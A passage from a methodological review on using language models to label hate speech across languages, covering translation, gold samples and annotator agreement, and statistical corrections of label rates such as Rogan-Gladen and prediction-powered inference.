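| Tamil-English mix | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The decision changed for about 27% of texts in the mixed version and 56% in Tamil. The classifier let less hate through in both versions, but mainly because it sent many more texts to reviewers. A harmless statement that there is nothing bad about being a Muslim went to review in English and was flagged in the mixed version.

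The researchers had chosen both cutoffs on English texts, and they worked differently once the scores shifted. The same can happen when an LLM annotator turns probabilities into labels, so a cutoff that works in English needs to be tested again in every other language and on posts that mix languages.

### Safety training and refusals

Safety training, which is mostly in English, may also contribute to the differences between languages. Even *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a recent model built for moderation, has explicit training in only 12 languages. A model might therefore understand an insult in Urdu without having learned to treat it as harmful, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues suspect.

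The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The meme study reports that GPT-4o mini, when given instructions in the language of the meme, flagged harmless memes because they contained sensitive words, and it attributes this to safety training centred on English. But weaker understanding of the instructions could have the same effect. Developers of open-weight models often release versions from before and after safety training. If the gap in label rates between languages is much larger in the later version, safety training is probably part of the cause.

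Refusals had little influence in the Urdu study. The models refused only 29 of more than 22,000 translation requests, and GPT-4o made 23 of those refusals. The researchers left out the posts that the models refused to translate.

### When people disagree about what is hateful

A model's label can also differ from a human label because people in different places judge the same post differently. To study this without translation, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

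The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, but much of this disagreement would have arisen regardless of nationality. When Lee and colleagues formed groups of five at random from all the annotators, two such groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with an average of 21.2% for two countries. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points on average, although it added seven for Singapore and South Africa, the pair that disagreed most. Australia and Britain disagreed less than the random groups did.

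Even these differences may not be purely cultural. The researchers hired annotators through one company in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the remaining three countries, and each company may attract different kinds of people. The researchers also examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for the disagreement, followed by personal views on divisive topics. Some posts also required local knowledge. Annotators labeled a racist joke about Harlem "hate" in every country except South Africa, where they may not have known that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York.

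GPT-4 agreed with 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators in a country agreed (95.3% against 87.1%), so inconsistent labeling in Singapore doesn't fully explain it. Telling GPT-4 which country to consider changed 6.5% to 8% of its answers but did not bring them closer to that country's labels. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a new one.

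Whether such a gap counts as model error depends on whether the labels should follow one shared policy or local opinion. A researcher who wants to know what Singaporeans find hateful needs labels from Singaporeans, and should count a model that reproduces American judgements as wrong. A parallel-text test shows only that the model's answer changed, so it can't be used to decide which standard the labels should follow.

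### Translating first or labelling the original

If a model labels English best, translating every post into English first might help. Two large comparisons reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tests whether translating posts into English helps classifiers rank toxic posts above harmless ones. For 16 of its 17 languages, the researchers compared the best combination of a translation system and an English toxicity classifier with the best available classifier that read the original posts and had not been trained on similar data. Translating first gave better rankings in 13 languages. The researchers had many more combinations than original-language classifiers to choose from, which somewhat favours translation, but translation still did better in 12 languages when they fixed the classifiers in advance.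 Against classifiers trained on data like the test posts, it did better in only three of seven languages.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B as the annotator. In six of the seven languages with the least text, it labelled its own English translations more accurately than the originals. This supports part of Kara-Isitt and colleagues' argument, since the model could extract more information from these posts than its direct labels suggested. But in these languages, an English classifier usually did even better on the same translations.

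*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* tested seven general-purpose models on memes in six languages, with captions either in their original language or translated by Google Translate. Every model scored highest on the original captions. The researchers attribute this to meaning lost in translation, such as Bengali sarcasm that became bland statements in English. Native speakers rated 50 translated captions for each pair of languages on a four-point scale. Translations into English averaged 4.00 for German, 3.75 for Arabic, 3.00 for Bengali and 2.89 for Spanish.

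Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The meme study translated only the captions, not the text inside the images, so the input often mixed two languages. Memes also rely heavily on humour and local references. Several of the study's models were stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, and none of its languages had as little training text as Amharic, so the models had less to gain from an English version. Translation seems most useful when the annotating model handles a language much worse than the translation system does.

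Hate rates can still differ by language after posts are translated into English, because translation quality also varies by language. In the Meta study, translation gave classifiers a larger advantage in languages with more text and better translations. A rate based on translated German posts could therefore be more accurate than one based on translated Amharic posts, even though the annotator read only English in both cases.

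Translation systems can also refuse to translate toxic posts. Llama 3.1 8B did so in every language in the Meta study, and extra training on translation reduced the refusals. The retrained model translated every post that people checked by hand. Anyone who translates posts before labeling them should count refusals and missing translations for each language.

Labelling both versions can be better than choosing one. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues sent a text to human review whenever the classifier made different decisions about the English and mixed versions. Compared with using the mixed version alone, this cut the share of harmless texts flagged from 10.4% to 4.6% and the share of hateful texts allowed from 1.1% to 0.3%, but raised the share sent to review from 29.7% to 35.5%. The English version was the original text, though, and a machine translation would probably help less.

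### Whether newer models are closing the gap

The hate speech tests described above used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent models have nearly closed the gap between languages on some other tasks. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports a gap of 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and no clear gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of mathematics problems in several languages. The small open model Gemma 3 1B had a gap of 24.7%, so small models may still be a poor choice for annotating posts outside English.

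The difference between languages is larger on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested models as agents carrying out tasks in English and ten other languages. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8 points lower. With one attempt, Claude's gap was 14.0 points. An annotator usually labels each post once, so the one-attempt figure is the closer comparison. Errors in the translated tasks may account for some of the gap.

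General progress in language models may improve hate speech labeling less than it improves mathematics, because the right label can depend on a new slang term or a local joke. Reports from platforms are also inconclusive. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian that Meta's AI moderation struggles with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more violations. Those figures are averages, which can improve even while results in a language with few posts get worse.

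Standard safety tests may not reveal such a decline. In a 2026 audit in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Mustafa and Wu found systematic gaps in how these tests cover languages with little training text. Two collections can help fill these gaps for hate speech. Multilingual HateCheck has test posts written by native-speaking experts in ten languages, and AfriHate has posts in fifteen African languages, labeled by native speakers who know the local culture.

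Researchers can also run a parallel-text test on their own model and posts. The model labels 1,000 original posts twice, then a reworded version of each post in the same language, and then a translation that bilingual speakers have checked. The repeat run shows how many labels change by chance, and the reworded posts show how many change with the wording. If translation changes clearly more labels than rewording does, the language itself probably affects the labels. With 1,000 posts, if 16% of labels change, the margin of error on that figure is about 2.3 percentage points.

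## Checking the labels against human speakers

A parallel-text test can show that a model's errors depend on the language, but only people who speak each language can count those errors. They label a gold sample to compare with the model's labels, and this sample needs as much planning as the prompt.

### Who labels, and how many people per post

Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 annotators, three for each language or country in their study. They screened applicants for native or near-native fluency, annotation experience and knowledge of local usage. For languages with several varieties, they tried to recruit people from different countries or regions. Pay ranged from $5 to $24 an hour. The three annotators labelled every tweet independently, and the majority label counted. When all three chose different labels, they discussed the tweet until they agreed on one. The lead author then checked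 every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

Having three labels per post matters most when hate is rare. Suppose an annotator recognises 80% of hateful posts and wrongly marks 0.5% of the others as hate. In 10,000 posts, 29 of them hateful, the annotator finds about 23 of the hateful posts and wrongly marks about 50 others. If three such annotators make their mistakes independently, a majority vote finds about 26 and wrongly marks about one. The gain is smaller if they all misunderstand the same slang, because the majority will then be wrong too.

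Going beyond three labels per post helps less. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) simulated a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. With 200 items, raising the number of annotators per item from 3 to 12 increased the share of good models that passed from 96% to only 99%. Extra money is usually better spent on labeling more posts. At 100 posts an hour, three people labeling 2,000 posts each would work 60 hours in total, which would cost $300 to $1,440 at the rates above.

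Tonneau and colleagues also hid two known hateful posts in each batch of 2,500 tweets, along with two posts that tested other labels. An annotator who missed any of the four had to redo the batch. This catches annotators who aren't reading, but one who recognises only 70% of hateful posts would still pass both hate checks about half the time. Twenty hidden posts would give a rough measure of skill. The lead author's review left out tweets that none of the three annotators had flagged, so nobody checked those again. Rereading the unflagged tweets with high classifier scores would find some of the missed hate.

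Bilingual annotators may label the same post differently in each language. Bilingual people often report that insults feel weaker in a language they learned later. A German who learned English at school might label a post hate in German and only offensive in English. To measure this, researchers can give bilingual speakers the same posts in both languages a few weeks apart. If the speakers change 12% of their labels, a model that changes 16% is only slightly less stable. This effect is also a reason to have native speakers label the gold sample in each language, instead of using one bilingual team for all languages.

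### Finding enough hateful posts

At the average prevalence of 0.29% on Twitter, a random sample of 500 posts contains one or two hateful posts on average, too few to measure recall, and almost a quarter of such samples contain none. Finding 100 hateful posts requires a random sample of about 34,500, and even then the margin of error on a recall of 80% is about eight percentage points.

Using a classifier's scores to choose posts can reduce the number that speakers need to read. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 posts, of which 290 are hateful, and a classifier that places half of the hateful posts in the top 3.2% of scores, as in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Speakers label 1,000 posts drawn at random from the 3,200 with the highest scores and another 1,000 drawn at random from the remaining 96,800. The researcher then weights each labelled post by the number of posts it represents.

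| Classifier score | Posts | Labelled | Weight | Hateful posts found | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3.2% | 3,200 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 45 | 144 |
| The rest | 96,800 | 1,000 | 96.8 | 2 | 194 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 47 | 338 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.34%, fairly close to the true 0.29%. Without the weights it would be 47 out of 2,000, or 2.35%.

The weights matter just as much for recall. Suppose the LLM annotator labels 40 of the 45 high-scoring hateful posts as hate and misses both low-scoring ones. Its unweighted recall is 40 of 47, or 85%, but its weighted recall is 128 of an estimated 338, or 38%. If it had caught one of the two low-scoring posts, its weighted recall would be 67%. The sample contains too few low-scoring posts if a single one can move the result by 29 percentage points.

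In this example, sampling by score gives the researcher 47 hateful posts to test the model on, instead of about six, but it does not make the prevalence estimate more precise. The margin of error is about 0.23 percentage points, the same as for 2,000 posts drawn at random, because half of the hateful posts are spread thinly among the low scores. Labelling 5,000 low-scoring posts instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 0.11 points. In a language where the classifier ranks posts poorly, an even larger share of the sample has to come from the low scores.

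### What agreement can show

Two annotators can agree on 98% of posts without agreeing on a single hateful one. Suppose each labels 10 of 1,000 posts as hate, with no posts in common. They disagree on those 20 and agree on the other 980. Two people who each picked 10 posts at random would agree on 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98.02% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01, slightly worse than chance.

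Annotators can have high raw agreement but low kappa. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, annotators also marked scams and adult content, and raw agreement exceeded 97% for both. The average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams.

The four models that Pramanik and colleagues tested on Bengali comments had a kappa of −0.001 with each other for sarcasm. They mostly agreed that comments were not sarcastic, which was also the fallback label, and no comment was labelled sarcastic by all four. Of the 500 comments that humans also labelled, Gemini marked two as sarcastic and the humans marked 35. Even if the humans' 35 included both of Gemini's, its kappa with them would be only 0.10, despite 93% raw agreement.

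For hate, the models' kappa with each other was about 0.39, close to the values for Tonneau and colleagues' trained speakers of Spanish and Portuguese. However, the models missed most of the comments that humans had marked as hateful. Kappa between models measures how similar their labels are, so models that make the same mistakes can still have a high kappa.

Trained speakers often disagree as well:

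| Language | Fleiss' kappa for hate, offensive and neutral |
|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 |
| German | 0.62 |
| French | 0.51 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.43 |
| English | 0.42 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.36 |

Kappa was 0.64 for tweets from the United States, well above the 0.42 for English tweets in general. This may be because the general sample mixes varieties of English that no single annotator knows equally well.

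These kappa values are a poor measure of agreement on hate in particular. Offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones in all eight languages, so kappa mostly reflects how well the annotators separated offensive tweets from neutral ones. A gold sample should come with a separate kappa for hate against everything else.

Kappa still depends on how common hate is in the sample. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80% of hateful posts, wrongly flag 1% of the others and make their mistakes independently. If half of the posts are hateful, their kappa is 0.65. If 0.29% are hateful, it is 0.15, with the same error rates. Kappas from two languages are therefore comparable only if the samples contain similar shares of hate. Reporting positive agreement, which is how often a second annotator also chooses "hate" when the first one does, helps too. In the example with 98% raw agreement, positive agreement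 is zero.

### One correct label or a range of opinions

Some researchers object to majority voting because it treats the outvoted annotator as mistaken. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, argues that several answers can be plausible for the same text. It reports that agreement was too low to consider either human or model labels reliable enough for training classifiers. In hate speech annotation, the outvoted person may be the one who understands the post best. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises offensive content.

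A comparison of hate rates between languages applies one policy everywhere, so it needs one label per post. Researchers should still publish all three votes. Readers can then recalculate each language's rate by counting every post with at least one vote for hate, and see whether the order of the languages changes.

A model can match annotators as a whole while disagreeing with some groups of them. Omar and colleagues examined this with a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators fall into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed their test when it used labels from all annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed within every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A model can also fail because there are too few labels to show that it is good enough, so these results don't prove that the three models misjudge what Latinx people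 find unsafe. But they are a reason to collect more labels from that group.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

If trained speakers reach a kappa of only 0.36 with each other, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match their majority label almost every time. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the model with individual annotators. Their alternative annotator test requires at least three people who have labelled the same set of items, usually 50 to 100.

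The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks who agrees better with the others, the model or the person left out. Suppose Ana and Ben label a post hate, Carla labels it offensive and the model labels it hate. With Carla left out, the model matches both remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, the model and Ana each match one of the remaining two, and a tie counts for both. Across all posts, the model beats an annotator if a statistical test supports

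share of posts where the model wins or ties > share where the annotator wins or ties − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if, after a correction for running several tests, it beats at least half of the annotators.

The basic version of this test is unsuitable when hateful posts are rare. A model that labelled every post neutral would tie with the annotators on nearly all of them and pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose giving more weight to posts from rare classes. But this weighting makes the sample less informative. By their formula, 100 posts of which five are hateful carry only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. The usual 50 to 100 posts are enough only if a good share of them are hateful.

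Omar and colleagues' newer test avoids much of this problem by using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It repeatedly draws a random set of posts with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if the results show, with 95% confidence, that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%. The annotators don't all have to label the same posts. About 100 posts are often enough, but a task with only two labels needs more.

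None of the 11 models that Omar and colleagues tested on text passed on their hate speech dataset, where human agreement was 0.53. Replacing one human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement to 0.50. That was within the permitted loss of 0.047, but with only 300 posts, the result was too uncertain for the model to pass. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreement fell to 0.31. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did pass on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, where human agreement was higher. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may be out of date. In Bangla, Hasan and colleagues also found that none of their models reached human reliability when accuracy, reasoning and stability were considered together.

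A pass also means different things in different languages, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. With the kappas above, a model could pass in Spanish if it lowered agreement by 0.05, to 0.31, but the same loss would fail in Turkish. The test becomes meaningless when the annotators barely agree. In simulations with human agreement below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, however much the annotators agree.

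The two tests gave the same result in 68 of the 94 cases where Omar and colleagues could compare them. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the newer test and none passed the older one. Researchers should therefore decide which test to use before they see the results.

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot and colleagues (2025) found that models often disagreed with people about individual posts but ranked hate speech classifiers in a similar order to people. A ranking can still be right despite many labeling errors if they lower every classifier's score by about the same amount. It could be wrong if one of the classifiers had been trained on the judging model's labels, because that classifier would get credit for repeating the model's mistakes. If the errors differ between languages, they also distort a comparison of hate rates.

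### Why several models can't replace speakers

Combining several models' labels seems to avoid the need to hire speakers. If three models each mislabel 20% of posts and their errors are independent, their majority label is wrong on only 10.4% of posts. Models do make somewhat different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on two sets of difficult exam questions. On the larger set, even leading models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions.

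But a vote can't recover hate that most of the models miss. In the Bengali study, three of the four models marked only 9 to 11 of the 500 comments as hateful, so a rule that required three models to agree could have flagged at most 15. It would have missed at least two thirds of the 46 comments the humans marked, and flagged fewer comments than Claude alone.

Shared errors are especially harmful when they affect one language more than another. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator that was right 85% of the time, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. A second was right 93.6% of the time but missed side effects mainly in treated patients, and gave 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed them mainly in untreated patients, and gave 1.43. The two more accurate annotators produced worse estimates because their errors fell mostly on one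 group. A panel of models that all miss Urdu insults would distort a comparison between Urdu and English in the same way, and the models' agreement would make the result look trustworthy.

Disagreement between models is still useful for choosing which posts speakers should read. Researchers can oversample posts that the models label differently, as long as they record each post's probability of selection and also include posts on which the models agree.

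### Pass and fail criteria for each language

Researchers should write down the criteria before they see any results and apply them to each language separately. Calderon and colleagues recommend this approach for a model that has to work in several domains, with a correction for the number of tests. The model and prompt also have to be final before researchers see the results. A prompt that they chose because it did well on the gold sample will look better than it is, so they need a separate set of labelled posts to develop the prompt.

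The following criteria would suit a comparison of hate rates between languages:

| What to check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Agreement between speakers | Kappa of at least 0.4 for hate against everything else, in samples with similar shares of hate |
| Recall | The whole 95% interval for weighted recall is above 70% |
| False positives | The whole 95% interval for the false positive rate is below recall × prevalence |
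| Replacement | The model passes Omar and colleagues' test |

The thresholds of 0.4 and 70% are judgement calls, and a platform that removes posts automatically would need stricter ones. With 100 hateful posts of equal weight, the model has to find about 80 to meet the recall criterion.

The limit on false positives ensures that at least about half of the model's hate labels are correct, so it is much stricter where hate is rarer. To show that a model with 80% recall meets the limit, speakers have to check about 620 random harmless tweets in French and 3,400 in Portuguese, even if the model labels none of them as hate.

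If speakers disagree with each other too much, researchers have to improve the guidelines and relabel the sample before they can judge any model. If a model's recall is too low, they can try another model or prompt, have people label a random sample in that language, or leave the language out. A model that fails only on false positives may still be usable if researchers know its error rates well enough to correct the hate rate. A language without a gold sample does not pass, even if the model does well in other languages.

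## Correcting label rates before comparing languages

Once a gold sample has shown an annotator's recall and false positive rate in a language, a researcher can turn the label rate into an estimate of prevalence. Solving the label rate equation for prevalence gives

prevalence = (label rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in an epidemiology journal in 1978. They meant it for medical screening tests, which also flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. The correction can reverse a comparison between languages, as in this invented example:

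| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Label rate | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Corrected prevalence | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The model labels twice as many posts hateful in language A as in language B, but hate is nearly twice as common in language B. In both languages, the hateful posts that the model finds make up about 1% of all posts. In language A, these are nearly all of the hateful posts, but the model also wrongly labels another 2% of all posts hateful. In language B, the model misses as many hateful posts as it finds.

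### Small errors in the false positive rate

Suppose speakers of language A judged 1,000 posts harmless, and the model had flagged 20 of them. The false positive rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.1% at the low end of that interval and 0.15% at the high end, so language A could have slightly more hate speech than language B or far less. A false positive rate above 3% would give a negative prevalence. Errors in recall matter much less, since a recall of 0.80 instead of 0.90 would raise the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

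The team at Pinterest that measures rule-breaking content normally reports the uncorrected label rate. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the label rate. In the example, the false positive rate is two thirds of the label rate in language A and a third in language B.

The final estimate has to account for the uncertainty in the error rates. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 test pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers then resampled the papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for the two error rates each time, and took the interval from the spread of corrected results. A test set of that size would be too small for hate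 speech, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that the correction becomes meaningless for cases as rare as one in a thousand unless the annotator makes almost no false positives. The researchers therefore applied it only to reports picked out by a first screen, 78% of which were real cases. They separately estimated how many cases the screen had missed and added that number to the total. A hate speech researcher could likewise apply the correction only to high-scoring posts, then add a separate estimate for low-scoring ones.

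### Why error rates can't be borrowed

Measuring error rates in every language is expensive, but reusing one language's rates for another can make the corrected prevalence badly wrong. In the example, correcting language B with language A's error rates gives a prevalence of −0.6%. Correcting language A with language B's gives 5.1%, more than four times the true figure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut in a different setting, where a language model graded exam answers written by two other models. Fiedler scored the grader by its recall minus its false positive rate, which is zero for a grader no better than chance. Mistral Large scored 0.40 on one model's mathematics answers and 0.52 on the other's. In biology it scored 0.09 and 0.38. Using one set of error rates for both models reversed their ranking in biology, and the uncertainty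 interval was narrow enough to make the wrong ranking look certain.

The formula divides any mismatch in error rates by recall minus the false positive rate, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the annotator is weak. In one of Fiedler's simulations, using the same error rates for both groups made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Finding no significant difference between two groups' error rates is not enough to justify sharing them, because a small sample can hide a difference that matters.

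Error rates measured on one dataset can be just as wrong for another in the same language, for example if one was collected using a list of insults and the other at random. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by measuring error rates on posts sampled the same way as the posts for which they estimate prevalence.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a correction that does not need separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. The model labels all the posts, and speakers label a random part of them. The researcher calculates how far the model's rate is from the speakers' rate on that part, and uses the difference to correct the model's rate on the rest. For a mean, such as the share of hateful posts, the estimate is

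(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ]

Here *f* is 1 if the model labels a post hate and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the same for the speakers' label. The first sum covers the *N* posts that only the model labelled, and the second covers the *n* posts that the model and the speakers both labelled. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *y*) / *n* + variance of (*f*) / *N*).

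Suppose the model labels a million posts in language A and marks 3.0% as hate. Speakers of the language label another 5,000 random posts and find 60 hateful ones, or 1.2%. The model marks 160 of the same 5,000 posts, or 3.2%, including 54 of the 60 hateful ones. The model's rate on this sample is 2.0 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for language A is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the corrected estimate less precise but not invalid, as long as the predictions don't depend on the human labels used for the correction. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until the model does well on the 5,000 posts breaks that condition.

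The loss of precision can be serious, though. In the example, the margin of error is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for the speakers' labels alone. Adding the million model labels made the estimate less precise because the model's wrong hate labels outnumber its correct ones. When hate is rare, this correction is more precise than the human labels alone only if more than about half of the model's hate labels are correct.

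*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the model's labels count:

human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate on the other posts − model's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. The researcher uses the data to calculate the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, which here is about a third. The sample contained slightly more flagged posts than the rest of the collection (3.2% against 3.0%), so it probably contained slightly more hate too. The estimate therefore falls from 1.20% to 1.13%.

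| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' labels alone | 1.20% | 0.30 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.97% | 0.47 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.00% | 0.41 points |
| PPI++ | 1.13% | 0.25 points |

The last three rows are ordered by precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the model is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as either. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as those from PPI++. Their simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so it is less certain how the methods behave with only a handful of hateful posts.

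### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to relate hate speech to other features of a post, such as its language or platform. Uncorrected labels can make such estimates unreliable, even when most of the labels are right. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

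Their method, design-based supervised learning, also adds human corrections to model labels, but speakers don't have to label every kind of post at the same rate. The researcher chooses posts for human labelling with a known probability π, which can be higher for some posts than for others. A small statistical model then learns from the human labels to predict whether a post is hateful, using the LLM's label and facts such as the post's language. To avoid overfitting, it makes its prediction for each post after training on other posts. With *g* for that prediction, each post gets the value

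*g* + (*R*/π) × (*y* − *g*)

where *R* is 1 if speakers labelled the post and 0 if they did not. The average of these values is the estimated prevalence, and a researcher can use them in a regression as if they were human labels.

Suppose that in language A the prediction for a flagged post is 0.34 and speakers label one flagged post in 30. An unlabelled flagged post counts as 0.34. A labelled one counts as 0.34 + 30 × 0.66 = 20.1 if the speakers found it hateful, and as 0.34 − 30 × 0.34 = −9.9 if they found it harmless. These values make no sense for single posts, but across labelled and unlabelled posts they average out to 1 for hateful posts and 0 for harmless ones.

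Choosing which posts to check by the model's label can make the estimate much more precise. If speakers of language A label 1,000 flagged posts and 4,000 unflagged ones, instead of 5,000 at random, the margin of error falls to about 0.14 points, because the model has already flagged 90% of the hate. But the estimate of the hate it missed would rest on about five posts. In language B, where the model misses half of the hate, the same split leaves a margin of about 0.31 points, hardly better than PPI++ with a random sample.

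The correction requires every post in the collection to have some chance of being labelled by a person. Egami and colleagues point out that it can't be used when the posts of interest aren't available at the time of labelling. A correction based on German posts therefore can't be applied to Urdu posts, or to next year's German posts.

### How often uncorrected labels give the wrong answer

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher would reach a false conclusion by trusting a model's labels. They took 37 labelling tasks, including three on hate speech, from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several reasonable prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in the other", as in a comparison between languages.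 They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels gave.

The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, the test missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Even when the direction was right, the differences calculated from the models' labels were off by an average of 41% to 77%.

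High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human annotators did not predict fewer wrong conclusions.

A researcher could often get a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their choice of models and prompts in advance and report results for every combination they try.

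Some of these errors are due more to significance tests than to the models. When a result is close to the 5% threshold, a few label changes can move it across, and error rates were highest for such results, at around 70%. The researchers also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so real hate speech data may be harder to label. However, the models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

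### How well the corrections work in practice

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false differences to roughly the rate for human labels alone, but they missed real differences more often than replacement alone did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

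Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, were more favourable to the corrections. They compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four datasets, one of them about offensive language in German. On average, both methods came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than the human labels alone did, and design-based supervised learning came closest. But on a dataset about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

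The two studies measured different things. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth on average and still leave an interval too wide to show a significant difference. When comparing hate rates, the size of the gap and its margin of error are more informative than whether the gap is statistically significant.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

A hard label gives only the most likely category, so it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, and compared corrections based on these probabilities with corrections based on hard labels. Using probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in only five when there was no human correction.

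One dataset had 2,974 comments labelled for hate speech, and the task was to estimate how Twitter and YouTube differed from Reddit, with human labels for 300 comments. These were the typical errors across the three models:

| Method | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.67–6.25 points | 4.84–5.78 points |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.81–4.86 points | 4.66–4.81 points |

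Prediction-powered inference with hard labels had a larger error than the human labels alone, which gave an error of 5.23 points. Qwen's uncorrected hard labels had the smallest error, 3.26 points, perhaps because Qwen made similar mistakes on all three platforms. A researcher could not have known that these labels were the most accurate option without human labels for the whole dataset.

Asking a model for probabilities can change its labels, as Reiter and colleagues found with confidence scores. Correcting the estimate with human labels removes the effect of that change, as long as the model labels every post using the same prompt.

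### When the human labels are wrong too

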